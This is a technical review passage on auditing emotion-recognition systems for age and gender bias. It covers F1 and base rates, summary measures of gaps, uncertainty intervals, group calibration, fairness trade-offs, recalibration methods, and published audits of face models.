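Papers on emotion recognition report F1 more often than error rates, but F1 is a poor measure of gaps between groups because it depends on how common the emotion is. *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) writes F1 in terms of the base rate and the error rates, which simplifies to:

F1 = 2b × TPR / (b + b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR)

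For the younger faces, with a base rate of 20%, F1 is 0.32 / 0.40 = 0.80. With the same error rates and a base rate of 10%, it is 0.16 / 0.225 = 0.71. Precision falls from 80% to 64% because there are fewer angry faces to detect correctly and more calm faces to mistake for angry ones. The drop can be much larger at more extreme base rates. Baygin and colleagues held the true-positive rate at 80% and the false-positive rate at 10%, and F1 fell from 0.84 to 0.02 as the base rate went from 50% to 0.1%.

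Base rates in real datasets differ enough between men and women to create large F1 gaps. In the same four datasets, 10.6% of men's faces and 3.7% of women's faces are angry. At those rates, a system with a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5% for both genders would score an F1 of 0.72 for men and 0.52 for women. An auditor could easily mistake this gap for strong evidence that the system is bad at recognising angry women.

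Differences in base rates can also hide a gap. If 43% of the older faces in the worked example had been angry, their F1 would have been 0.80, the same as for younger faces, despite a false-positive rate three times as high.

*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) shows that even the ranking of two systems can depend on the base rate. A system more cautious than the one in the example might find 60% of angry faces and raise false alarms for 1% of the others. At a base rate of 20%, its F1 would be 0.73, compared with 0.80 for the example system on younger faces. At a base rate of 5%, the cautious system would score higher, with an F1 of 0.67 compared with 0.58.

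Macro F1, the mean of the F1 scores for all emotions, has the same weakness because each of those scores depends on a base rate, as *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) points out. It also lets gaps in opposite directions cancel. If a system's F1 is 10 points higher for women on happiness and 10 points lower on anger, macro F1 shows no gap. *Emo-bias* therefore takes the absolute difference for each emotion before averaging. The result still includes any part of those differences that comes from the base rates.

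An auditor can avoid the problem by comparing true- and false-positive rates directly. According to *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024), the average true-positive rate across classes, which many papers call macro recall or balanced accuracy, also does not depend on base rates. If readers expect F1, the auditor can compute it for both groups at the same base rate. *Facing Imbalanced Data* (Jeni, Cohn and De la Torre, 2013) recommends a similar correction. Its tests of several scores on three databases of facial muscle movements found that uneven class frequencies lowered nearly all the scores, often dramatically.

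The one exception was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen angry face gets a higher anger score than a randomly chosen face without anger. Jeni and colleagues warn that it can mask poor performance. It can also mask a gap between groups. If a system adds the same amount to the anger score of every older face, their order and their AUC stay the same, but many more calm older faces exceed the cut-off and are wrongly labelled angry.

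### Turning many gaps into one number

Seven emotions and two kinds of error rate produce 14 gaps between two groups, but someone choosing between systems would want a single number. *Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) describes the usual way to get one in two steps. The auditor first combines the groups' scores within each emotion, for instance by taking their difference, and then combines the results across emotions.

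Most ways of combining numbers are versions of the generalised mean:

M = ((v₁ᵖ + v₂ᵖ + … + vₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary mean. With p = 2, it is the root mean square, which gives large gaps more weight. As p grows, the result approaches the largest value, and as p becomes very negative, it approaches the smallest. The smallest value is useful when the numbers are true-positive rates rather than gaps, because it is the rate for the group the system serves worst.

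These summaries can give completely different results. The next table shows four hypothetical systems, each tested on happiness, sadness, anger and fear. For younger people, each system has the same true-positive rate for all four emotions.

| System | TPR, younger | TPR, older (four emotions) | Mean gap | Root mean square | Maximum gap | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80%, 80%, 80%, 64% | **4.0** | 8.0 | 16 | 64% |
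| B | 80% | 77%, 77%, 75%, 71% | 5.0 | **5.6** | 9 | 71% |
| C | 80% | 74%, 74%, 74%, 74% | 6.0 | 6.0 | **6** | 74% |
| D | 92% | 80%, 80%, 80%, 80% | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12 | **80%** |

Each system ranks first on one measure. A has the smallest mean gap because it fails on only one emotion, but it is worse than all the others at recognising fear in older people. D has the largest mean gap but finds more cases than C in both groups, so choosing C over D would narrow the gap by making the system worse for everybody. A report should therefore always give the rates for each group alongside the gap.

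Hosseini and colleagues take the maximum over emotions because a mean may hide a severe problem with one of them. They then average the maxima over four criteria and over age, gender and race, which can hide such a problem again. *EMO-Debias* (Lin, Chou and colleagues, 2025) uses the root mean square for gaps in error rates. If one emotion triggers the action people worry about, such as an alert for anger, the gap for that emotion matters more than any summary across emotions.

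Published numbers are hard to compare because studies use the same words for different formulas. *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training* (2022) defines a gap as the difference between two groups, but Han and colleagues define it as a group's distance from the average of all groups. With two groups, the second definition gives half the value, so the 10-point difference in false-positive rates becomes a gap of 5 points. *EMO-Debias* computes its demographic parity gap by squaring the values for all emotions, adding them and taking the square root, without dividing by the number of emotions. A dataset with eight emotions therefore gets a score 15% higher than one with six, even if the gap for each emotion is the same.

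With more than two groups, averaging the gaps between them can make a serious gap look minor. D'Asaro and colleagues average over all pairs of groups. If a system does 20 points worse for people over 60 than for each of four younger age groups, only four of the ten pairs show any gap, and the average is 8 points. Some researchers weight groups by size, which gives the result for older people even less influence.

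### How certain a gap is

The system in the worked example found 80% of angry faces in both groups, but the older group had only 20 angry faces. The Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that are compatible with such a result:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from 58% to 92% for 16 out of 20, and from 74% to 85% for 160 out of 200 younger faces. The true gap could plausibly be as large as 18 points in either direction, so the audit has not shown that the system meets equal opportunity.

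The gap in false-positive rates is more reliable, because there are more faces without anger than with it. The interval is 4% to 7% for younger faces and 9% to 24% for older ones. The intervals don't overlap, and Fisher's exact test gives a probability of about 0.0014 for a difference this large if the true rates were equal.

These calculations assume that every example comes from a different person. If a dataset has many recordings of each speaker, the auditor can use a bootstrap that resamples speakers. It draws speakers at random from each group, with replacement, until it has as many as the original group. It includes all recordings of each speaker drawn, computes the gap and repeats the procedure thousands of times. The middle 95% of these gaps form the interval.

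Resampling individual recordings instead would make the result look much too certain. Baygin and colleagues constructed a test with 700 recordings of ten people and an accuracy of 86%. Treating the recordings as independent gives an interval of 83% to 88%, but resampling people gives 68% to 92%. Three people with many recordings also dominated the result, and accuracy was only 69% when each person counted equally.

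Resampling cannot make up for having very few people. If a system finds all ten angry faces in a group, every resample will also show 100%, so the bootstrap interval has no width. The Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%. In one speech dataset, D'Asaro and colleagues analysed just six speakers, three women and three men. Suppose the system does worse on every man than on any woman. Of the 20 ways to divide six people into two groups of three, two are this extreme, so the result has a 10% probability by chance. A test that treats speakers as the unit can therefore never reach the usual 5% level on this dataset, however large the gap is or however many recordings there are.

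Auditors should use a paired test to compare two systems on the same faces, for example before and after a repair. McNemar's test uses only the faces on which exactly one of the systems is right. Suppose a repair raises accuracy on the 100 older faces from 84% to 92% by correcting ten mistakes and introducing two new ones. If the repair made no real difference, a split at least as lopsided as ten to two would occur about 4% of the time. A test that ignores the pairing gives about 8%, so the improvement would not be significant at the 5% level. McNemar's test can't compare older with younger people, because the two groups consist of different faces, but it works for word-swap tests, in which each sentence exists in two versions. To test whether the repair narrowed the gap, auditors can compute the difference between the two systems' gaps in every bootstrap resample.

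Most audits test many gaps. An audit that covers seven emotions, two kinds of error rate and two attributes, age and gender, involves 28 comparisons. Dividing the 5% risk by 28, as before, gives a significance threshold of 0.0018. The gap in false-positive rates in the example is only just significant at that threshold.

Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real gaps. It compares the smallest of the 28 probabilities with 0.05/28, the next with 0.05/27, and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. If the auditor only wants a list of suspicious gaps to examine more closely, the Benjamini–Hochberg method is a better choice. It allows some false alarms but limits their expected share of the reported gaps to 5%.

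### Age and gender together

A system can have no gap by age and no gap by gender but still do worse for some combinations of the two. Suppose it detects anger in 90% of angry younger women and angry older men, but in only 70% of angry younger men and angry older women. If all four subgroups are the same size, the rate is 80% for women, men, younger people and older people, and the 20-point difference appears only when the subgroups are compared.

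Subgroups are small. If half of the 20 angry older faces in the example are women's and the system finds eight of those ten, the interval for older women runs from 49% to 94%.

Small groups also inflate summaries of gaps on average, because random error raises some groups' scores and lowers others', and a summary that ignores the sign counts both as gaps. Suppose a system's true detection rate for angry faces is 80% in each of six subgroups, and the test set has 20 angry faces per subgroup. The expected difference between the best and worst measured rates is then about 23 points, although the true difference is zero. With 200 angry faces per subgroup, it is still about 7 points. An auditor who divides people into more subgroups will almost always find a larger maximum gap.

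*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that this distortion affects all the common summaries, and proposes a correction for one of them, the variance between groups. On average, the measured variance equals the true variance plus the mean of the groups' squared standard errors, so subtracting this mean removes the distortion. In the example with six subgroups, the squared standard error is 0.80 × 0.20 / 20 = 0.008, which on average is all of the measured variance.

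An ordinary bootstrap doesn't solve the problem, because resampling adds a second round of random error. Lum and colleagues simulated a system that was equally accurate for 100 groups. In 1,000 runs, the ordinary 95% interval for the variance in accuracy between groups never contained the true value of zero. When they corrected for both rounds of error, more than 99% of the intervals did. In their test of a model that predicts income, the uncorrected interval indicated that the true-positive rate differed between eight age groups, but the corrected interval included zero.

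It seems better to report each subgroup's rate with its interval, even if the interval is very wide, than to leave out small groups. Leaving them out would avoid the noise, but then nobody would check whether the system works for them.

### Scores for valence and arousal

Systems that predict valence or arousal output a number, so there are no true or false positives to count. Researchers usually measure how closely the predictions follow the raters' scores instead. Pearson's r, the ordinary correlation, is a bad choice because a constant error doesn't affect it. Baygin and colleagues give an example in which the true scores run from 40 to 60 and every prediction is exactly 15 too high, yet the correlation is 1.00. A system that rated every older face as much sadder than it looks could also get a correlation of 1.00.

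The standard measure in this field is therefore the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), which also penalises such shifts:

CCC = 2 × r × s₁ × s₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the means of the predictions and the true scores, and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. The CCC is 1 only if every prediction is exactly right. In the example with predictions 15 too high, it is 0.25.

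Comparing the CCC between groups has a similar drawback to comparing F1, because the result depends on how much the true scores vary within each group. Suppose a system makes random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 for everybody. If the true valence scores have a standard deviation of 1.0 among younger people and 0.5 among older people, the CCC is 0.89 for the younger group and 0.67 for the older one. The system is equally precise for both groups, but its errors are larger relative to the spread of the older people's scores.

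An audit should therefore also report the average size of each group's errors and their signed average. The signed average shows whether the system rates one group as more unpleasant or more agitated than the raters do. If it rates older faces 0.5 points too low on valence, for instance, the signed average shows this directly, whereas a lower CCC could have several causes.

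## Checking confidence scores: calibration by group

Error rates describe the labels a system gives. Many systems also attach a probability to each label, and users often act on it. A car might suggest a break once the probability of stress passes 70%, and a film studio might average the probability of amusement over a thousand viewers. *Gender Bias When Using Artificial Intelligence to Assess Anorexia Nervosa* gives the example of a service that treats people with the highest scores first. If scores are 10 points too high for older people, older drivers get suggestions they don't need, and older patients are treated before younger ones who are just as ill. The studio's average for an older audience is also 10 points too high, and filming more viewers doesn't correct it.

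### Calibration within a group

A score is calibrated within a group if it matches the observed frequency in that group. Of all older faces with an anger score of 70%, 70% should be angry according to the labels, and the same should hold for every other score:

P(angry | score = s, group) = s

Exact scores rarely repeat, so auditors sort faces into bins with similar scores. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average difference between score and frequency, weighted by the number of faces in each bin. Most studies compute it for the label with the highest score, whichever emotion that is, and call its probability the system's confidence:

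ECE = Σ (faces in bin / all faces) × |share correct in bin − mean confidence in bin|

In the next example, a system has the same accuracy for two groups but is calibrated for only one.

| Mean confidence in bin | Younger faces | Correct | Older faces | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 100 (50%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| 70% | 300 | 210 (70%) | 200 | 140 (70%) |
| 90% | 500 | 450 (90%) | 700 | 560 (80%) |
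| All | 1,000 | 760 (76%) | 1,000 | 760 (76%) |

The ECE is 0 for younger faces and 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.08 for older ones. If a tool acted only on labels with about 90% confidence, about 10% of those labels would be wrong for younger people and 20% for older people.

ECE doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low, which a user who averages them needs to know. Mean confidence for the older faces is 82%, which is 6 points too high. The scores in the lowest bin are too low, which reduces the gap from 7 points to 6. For an anger alert, the auditor should compute ECE for the anger score alone, because in a bin that mixes labels, underconfidence about happiness can cancel out overconfidence about anger.

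A low ECE doesn't make a system useful. If 20% of faces are angry, a system that gives every face an anger score of 20% is perfectly calibrated but can't tell angry faces from the others. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 or 0), penalises such a system. However, it depends on the base rate, as F1 does. This system would get a Brier score of 0.16 in a group with 20% angry faces. In a group with 10%, an equally useless system that gave every face a score of 10% would get 0.09, which looks better.

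### Why small groups look worse

ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's error, so random errors can't cancel out across bins. Even if a score is exactly right, the measured frequency will be a little above or below it, and either difference raises ECE. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call this folding because taking absolute values makes negative errors positive. In their illustration, the expected measured error is 0.025 when the true error is 0.010, but 0.047 when the true error is 0.045. When the true error is zero, the expected measured error is about 0.8 standard errors (exactly √(2/π)).

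A perfectly calibrated system with the younger group's bins would have an expected ECE of about 0.02 on 1,000 faces and 0.08 on 50. If it were tested on 50 older people, it would look as badly calibrated as the system in the table. *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis* (2023) reports a model that seemed better calibrated for light-skinned people than for dark-skinned people only because the groups differed in size.

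A simple remedy is to compare the smaller group with random subsets of the larger group that are the same size. Both values remain too high, but the comparison is fairer. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) combines two other corrections. It chooses the number of bins from the data instead of fixing it at 15, and it subtracts an estimate of this upward bias.

Global inversion removed the most bias of the four corrections that Sadatsafavi and colleagues tested, though it could make estimates slightly less accurate when there was little bias to remove. It shrinks all measured errors by the same factor, chosen so that the shrunken errors plus random noise would on average produce the measured ECE. For the older group in the table, this lowers the ECE from 0.080 to about 0.075. In a group of 50 with the same percentages, the ECE would fall to about 0.02, and the auditor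 would have no good evidence of miscalibration. If the test set has several pictures of each person, the standard errors have to account for that too.

### Published results by age and gender

Hardly any published studies report calibration by age or gender for emotion recognition. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of fairness research on speech systems, illustrates group calibration with one study of voice disorders and one of depression and anxiety. For faces, there seems to be only one study of calibration by age and none by gender.

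In that study, Wang (2026), in *Faces or Models?*, tested five publicly available models on the posed photographs in FACES.

| Model | Training data | ECE, younger | ECE, older |
|---|---|---|---|
| QCS | RAF-DB | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| POSTER++ | RAF-DB | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| NLA | RAF-DB | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| QCS and POSTER++ | AffectNet | 0.03–0.06 | 0.03–0.06 |

Group size can't explain the gap, because FACES has almost as many older people as younger ones. The gap seems to arise because NLA was less accurate on older faces but almost as confident. It classified 61.5% of younger faces correctly and 46.8% of older ones. If it was overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy, so its mean confidence was about 82% for younger faces and 80% for older ones.

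The AffectNet models also lost accuracy on older faces, but their confidence fell with it. Their scores for individual emotions may still be unreliable. The models labelled 62% of neutral older faces sad or angry, and an ECE that pools all labels can't show whether their sadness and anger scores were too high.

In the largest study of a related task, *A multimodal Bayesian Network for symptom-level depression and anxiety prediction*, Norbury, Fairs and colleagues (2025) predicted from people's speech whether they had reported symptoms of depression or anxiety. Most of the researchers were from thymia, a company that develops such systems. On about 1,500 test speakers, the ECE for people under 35 differed from that for older people by 0.006 for depression and 0.002 for anxiety. The differences by birth sex were larger, at 0.036 and 0.017. Group size probably explains some of the difference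 by sex, since the test set had almost twice as many women as men. With ten equally full bins, the two ECEs would differ by roughly 0.01 even if the scores were perfectly calibrated for both sexes.

Other studies are too small to be conclusive. *A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection* (2026) divides speakers by age and gender, but has only six women in its youngest age group.

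### When observers disagree

ECE requires a correct answer for every face, but observers often disagree about emotions. If six of ten observers see anger, three see disgust and one sees a neutral face, dataset builders usually record "anger" and drop the other votes. A system that outputs 60% anger, 30% disgust and 10% neutral matches the votes exactly. But on a test set of such faces, its top label would be counted as correct 100% of the time with a confidence of only 60%, giving an ECE of 0.40.

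Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, using a dataset in which 100 people judged how each pair of sentences was logically related. A hypothetical classifier that output the exact vote shares had an ECE of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of a real language model. They recalibrated the language model with temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number to make all its predictions more or less confident. Its ECE fell to 0.03, but its average distance from the votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

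An audit by age can find a gap for this reason alone. In FACES, according to Wang, human raters chose the intended expression 85% of the time for younger faces and 76% for older ones. Suppose the intended expression got the most votes for every photograph. A system that output the exact vote shares would have an ECE of 0.15 for younger faces and 0.24 for older ones, even though it matched the raters in both groups. It would look underconfident, so auditors should report the direction of the errors as well as their size.

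Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, proposes a small change to the formula that solves this problem. For an anger score, the auditor replaces the share of faces labelled angry in each bin with the mean share of observers who voted for anger:

SMECE = Σ (faces in bin / all faces) × |mean anger score in bin − mean vote share in bin|

In Leznik's simulation, a model that gave the true probabilities had a SMECE of 0. When a cut-off turned the probabilities into yes-or-no labels, its ECE stayed at 0.115 whether the test had 500 examples or 10,000. Leznik also argues that ECE favours overconfident models when each label is a random draw from the true probabilities, but this seems wrong because ECE compares averages within a bin, and the random draws average out to the true probabilities. So an auditor who has only one randomly chosen observer's label per face can still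 use ordinary ECE to check calibration against votes.

The number of votes matters more for measures that compare each face separately, like the distance used by Baan and colleagues. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) uses five listeners per clip. If 60% of all possible listeners would hear anger in a clip, the share among five will differ from 60% by 17 points on average, so a model that correctly predicts 60% would appear to be off by that much. SMECE averages over many clips before taking the difference, which removes most of this noise.

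Datasets that allow several emotions at once also need a rule for when an emotion counts as present. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) counts an emotion as present if even one annotator chose it. Under this rule, a system whose confidence in each emotion matches the share of annotators who chose it will look underconfident whenever annotators disagree.

The right target depends on what the score should mean. If a call centre wants an alert whenever most people would hear anger, the score should be the probability of an "angry" majority. If it wants to know what share of people would hear anger, the score should match the share of votes for "angry". Both targets reflect what listeners hear, which may differ from what the caller feels.

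### Why calibration conflicts with equal error rates

Norbury and colleagues' anxiety predictions had similar calibration errors for women and men, but a gap of 0.251 in equalised odds. Among people with anxiety, the model detected it more often in women than in men, which the researchers link to the higher base rate among women. When base rates differ, a model usually cannot achieve both equal calibration and equalised odds.

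The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova derived an identity that explains why in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a study of software that predicts reoffending. With p as the base rate:

false-positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × true-positive rate

The system correctly labels a share p × TPR of a group as angry. For every correct "angry" label, there are (1 − precision) / precision wrong ones, so the share of the group wrongly labeled angry is p × TPR × (1 − precision) / precision. Dividing this by 1 − p, the share of the group that isn't angry, gives the false-positive rate.

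Suppose 20% of people in one group are angry and 10% in another, and a classifier's precision and true-positive rate are both 0.8 in each group. The false-positive rate must then be 5% in the first group (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8) and 2.2% in the second. An "angry" label is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but calm people in the first group are more than twice as likely to get one by mistake.

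Widely used face datasets have differences of this size. *Less can be more* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues, 2024) reports that 4.9% of women's faces and 12.7% of men's in AffectNet are angry, and 55.8% and 38.8% are happy, with gender estimated by software. If precision and true-positive rate were both 0.8 for each gender, the system would wrongly label 1.0% of the women who are not angry as angry, and 2.9% of the men who are not. It would wrongly label 25% of the women who are not happy as happy, and 13% of the men who are not.

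Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, without any cut-off. They consider three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who are angry have the same average anger score in each group.
- People who are not angry have the same average anger score in each group.

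Their theorem states that all three can hold only if the system predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. The core of the argument takes a few lines. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate b. If x is the average score of angry people and y that of everyone else, then b × x + (1 − b) × y = b, which rearranges to:

y / (1 − x) = b / (1 − b)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the left side is too, so the base rates must be equal. The only exception is x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that even approximately satisfying the conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

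Emotion can rarely be predicted perfectly from the data, since even observers disagree. Laboratory datasets such as FACES usually have equal base rates by design, so a system can meet all three conditions on FACES and still fail at least one of them in use. In everyday photographs, the conflict between the conditions is more severe for some emotions than for others. In AffectNet, it matters for anger and happiness but hardly at all for fear, which appears in 2.2% of women's faces and 2.3% of men's. These base rates come from the labels, so biased labelling can also create or hide a conflict.

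### Repairing scores and cut-offs after training

Developers can adjust a system's scores without retraining it. The usual method is Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, a and c, to labelled examples:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + c

Confidence scores can be recalibrated by multiplying the log-odds of each score s, log(s / (1 − s)), by a number a and adding a number c. Changing c moves all scores up or down, and an a between 0 and 1 makes them less extreme. Fitting a and c separately for each group can remove a calibration gap between groups.

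In *Beyond Global Metrics*, Estevez, Bonomi and colleagues (2025) checked calibration by group for a related task, detecting voice disorders, using about 2,000 German speakers in six age and gender groups. The share of healthy speakers ranged from 76% among young women to 4% among older men. They measured the scores with normalised cross-entropy, where lower is better and 1 is no better than knowing the base rate. After a single recalibration for everyone, the system scored 0.65 on the whole test set but about 1.0 when averaged over groups. Its predictions mostly reflected how likely speakers of a given age were to be ill. A model given only age and gender matched its accuracy of 83%.

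Recalibrating each group separately improved the scores, sometimes by a lot, and made them less overconfident. But five of the six groups stayed above 0.9. When a is positive, Platt scaling keeps the order of the scores within a group, so it can't help a system that fails to distinguish healthy voices from disordered ones.

The repair also depends on the base rate in the data used to fit it. Suppose a developer calibrates an anger score on posed faces, 20% of them angry, and then uses the system on faces of which only 10% are angry. If angry and calm faces each get the same spread of scores as before, a score of 80% will be right only 64% of the time.

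Better calibration does not necessarily narrow gaps in error rates. *KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing clinical models, compared Platt scaling per group with adjusted cut-offs. For diabetes, with patients grouped by insurance, Platt scaling widened the gap in equalised odds from 0.602 to 0.681, whereas adjusting the cut-offs reduced it to 0.347. For sepsis, Platt scaling reduced the gap from 0.443 to 0.411, and adjusting the cut-offs reduced it to 0.157.

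Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed a separate cut-off for each group in the paper that introduced equalised odds. If a system misses more angry women than angry men, for example, a lower cut-off for women can equalise the true-positive rates. Equalising the false-positive rates as well may require making some decisions at random. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) extends the method to overlapping groups, such as women and people over 60, with one adjustable number per group.

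If each group has its own cut-off, two people with the same probability of being angry can get different labels. If missing an angry caller is three times as bad as a false alarm, and the scores are calibrated, errors do the least harm on average when the system flags callers above 25% in every group. A company that uses separate cut-offs to equalise error rates therefore has to judge that equality is worth the extra harm.

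A compromise is to keep the scores calibrated and equalise only one kind of error, such as missed cases. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) does this by taking randomly chosen people in the group that the system serves better and replacing their scores with the group's base rate. This narrows the gap only by making the system worse for that group, and the researchers who proposed it call it unsatisfactory.

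Multicalibration aims for calibration in many overlapping groups at once. An algorithm finds a group and a range of scores where the average score is wrong, corrects those scores, and repeats until every remaining error is below a limit α. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced the idea and proved it feasible for any collection of large groups. In practice, the algorithm may not beat simpler methods. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites experiments in which ordinary calibration of the whole model sometimes led to better multicalibration than setting data aside for a separate correction step.

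The guarantee is also weak for small groups. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues, 2025) weights each group's error by its share of the data, so the weighted error for a group that makes up 0.1% of the data can never exceed 0.001. Women over 54 make up about that share of the four web datasets described earlier. With α = 0.01, a system could be completely wrong about them and still pass.

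All these repairs require knowing each person's group, or guessing it. Bharti and colleagues calculate how much a guess can hide. The error for the true group is at most the error measured for the guessed group plus the smaller of two numbers:

min(e, √(e × MSE))

Here e is the share of people whose group membership is guessed wrongly, and MSE is the model's mean squared error. With an MSE of 0.09 and a gender guess that is wrong for 3% of people, the extra term is 0.03. If people over 60 make up a tenth of the data and the age-group guess is wrong for 5% of all people, the extra term is 0.05, which is half the largest error the definition allows for a group of that size.

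Some newer methods don't need group labels once the system is in use. *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (2026) compares several of them on face verification, the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. The best methods lowered the overall ECE from 0.11 to about 0.006 but left the gap in error rates between groups roughly unchanged.

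## Audits of face-based systems

Every audit so far on posed studio photographs has found that face systems do worse on older people, often by 10 points or more. The largest audit on everyday photographs found smaller gaps between age groups than between women and men. The test sets probably explain much of this disagreement, because the everyday photographs show hardly anyone over 54.

### Four commercial systems

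In *Age Bias in Emotion Detection* (2021), Kim, Bryant and colleagues tested the emotion features of Amazon Rekognition, Face++, Microsoft Face (which no longer offers emotion recognition) and Sighthound. They ran all four on the FACES photographs, in which 171 adults pose six expressions, and took the emotion with the highest confidence as each system's answer. They ran the test in 2019 and again in 2020, after the companies had updated their software.

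All four systems were most accurate for young adults (19 to 31) and least accurate for older adults (69 to 80), for whom mean accuracy did not exceed 68%. The differences between the companies were small, with Microsoft doing best on young adults and Amazon on the other two age groups. Differences between women and men did not explain the age gap. Base rates cannot explain it either, because they are almost equal across age groups in FACES.

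Kim and colleagues contrast the 68% with the accuracy of human judges, which they put at 95% or more. But Wang reports lower figures for the FACES raters, 85% for younger faces and 76% for older ones. The commercial systems were therefore much closer to human performance than the 2021 comparison suggests.

### Which expressions the models misread

Gaya-Morey and colleagues trained three networks on 257,168 AffectNet images and tested them on posed photographs of children, adults and older people. The table shows macro F1, averaged over five training runs and six expressions, before they tried to reduce the gap between age groups.

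| Network | Under 18 | 18 to 59 | 60 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | 0.778 | 0.831 | 0.733 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.744 | 0.826 | 0.754 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.781 | 0.845 | 0.753 |

The audited systems scored 7 to 10 points lower on older people than on adults under 60. They also scored lower on children than on adults, and the Swin Transformer did about as badly on children as on older people.

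The biggest problem was with older people's neutral faces, which all three networks often classified as sad or angry. They made this mistake less often with younger adults. With children they made the opposite mistake, classifying many sad or angry faces as neutral. They also misclassified older people's sad faces as disgusted. F1 differed by less than 0.1 between age groups for anger, disgust and happiness.

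These results have two weaknesses. The test set for older people has 114 images per expression, all from FACES, whereas the adult photographs come from five datasets, so some of the gap could reflect differences between studios. Also, the standard deviations in the table, which are at most 0.02, only measure how much each score changed when the researchers retrained the network, and don't include the uncertainty from testing on a limited number of people.

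Wang avoided both problems by using only FACES photographs and resampling by person to calculate the intervals. Wang tested the five models without further training.

| Model | Training data | Young | Middle-aged | Older | Gap, young to older (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCS | AffectNet | 92.0% | 84.8% | 78.2% | 13.7 (9.5 to 18.1) |
| POSTER++ | AffectNet | 89.2% | 82.4% | 77.5% | 11.7 (7.4 to 16.1) |
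| QCS | RAF-DB | 77.7% | 68.6% | 62.6% | 15.2 (10.6 to 19.7) |
| POSTER++ | RAF-DB | 74.3% | 67.3% | 60.7% | 13.6 (9.6 to 17.7) |
| NLA | RAF-DB | 61.5% | 55.8% | 46.8% | 14.7 (9.9 to 19.4) |

The two audits agree well. Combining the young and middle-aged groups, as in the first audit, shrinks the gap for the AffectNet models to 8 to 10 points.

Training data affected which expressions the models misread. The models trained on AffectNet recognised more than 90% of young people's neutral faces but only about 30% of older people's. For the models trained on RAF-DB, the drop in accuracy for older people was much smaller on neutral faces and much larger on fear, disgust and anger. An auditor therefore can't assume that a new system will misread the same expressions as an old one, even if the overall gap is similar.

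The AffectNet models' weakness on older adults' neutral faces matters more in daily life than in the test, because only one in six FACES photographs is neutral, while people's faces are at rest most of the time. If 80% of the faces a care-home camera records were neutral and the rest were spread evenly over the other five expressions, the error rates Wang measured imply that QCS trained on AffectNet would be right about 94% of the time for young adults and 44% for older ones. The gap would grow from 14 points in the test to about 50.

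Gaya-Morey and colleagues found that F1 for fear rises with age, but this apparent advantage for older people may be partly an artefact of the data. They attribute the rise to fewer confusions with surprise and suggest that the networks associate forehead wrinkles with fear. But FACES has no surprised faces, so no surprised older person could be mislabelled as afraid. If a network correctly labels 70 of 100 fearful faces but also labels 20 of 100 surprised faces as fear, its F1 for fear is 0.74. Without the surprised faces, the same network would score 0.82. The true gap in macro F1 may therefore be slightly larger than the published one.

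Wang also tested several technical explanations for the age gap. Adjusting for lighting and exposure did not remove it, and among faces with equally intense expressions, older ones were 1.3 to 2.4 times as likely as younger ones to be misread. Cropping affected the RAF-DB models more than age did. When Wang widened the margin around the face by 30% of the detected box, these models' accuracy on young faces fell by 26 to 44 points, and two of them no longer recognised any happy faces. The age gap, averaged over all five models, stayed between 12 and 14 points. An auditor who uses the wrong crop can therefore badly underestimate a model's accuracy and still measure its age gap correctly.

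### What saliency maps can explain

Gaya-Morey and colleagues used saliency maps to find out why the networks misread older faces. A saliency map shows how much a tiny change to each pixel would change the network's score for an expression. The researchers computed a map for each test image, aligned the maps so that eyes and mouths coincided, and averaged them by expression and age group.

For disgust, the maps highlighted the nose and mouth. The maps for sadness, anger and neutral faces largely overlapped, highlighting the forehead, the eyes and the corners of the lips. The researchers suggest that this overlap makes the three easy to confuse, and that wrinkles in these areas influence which one the system picks for older people. They also suspect that folds around the nose and mouth make older people's sadness look like disgust.

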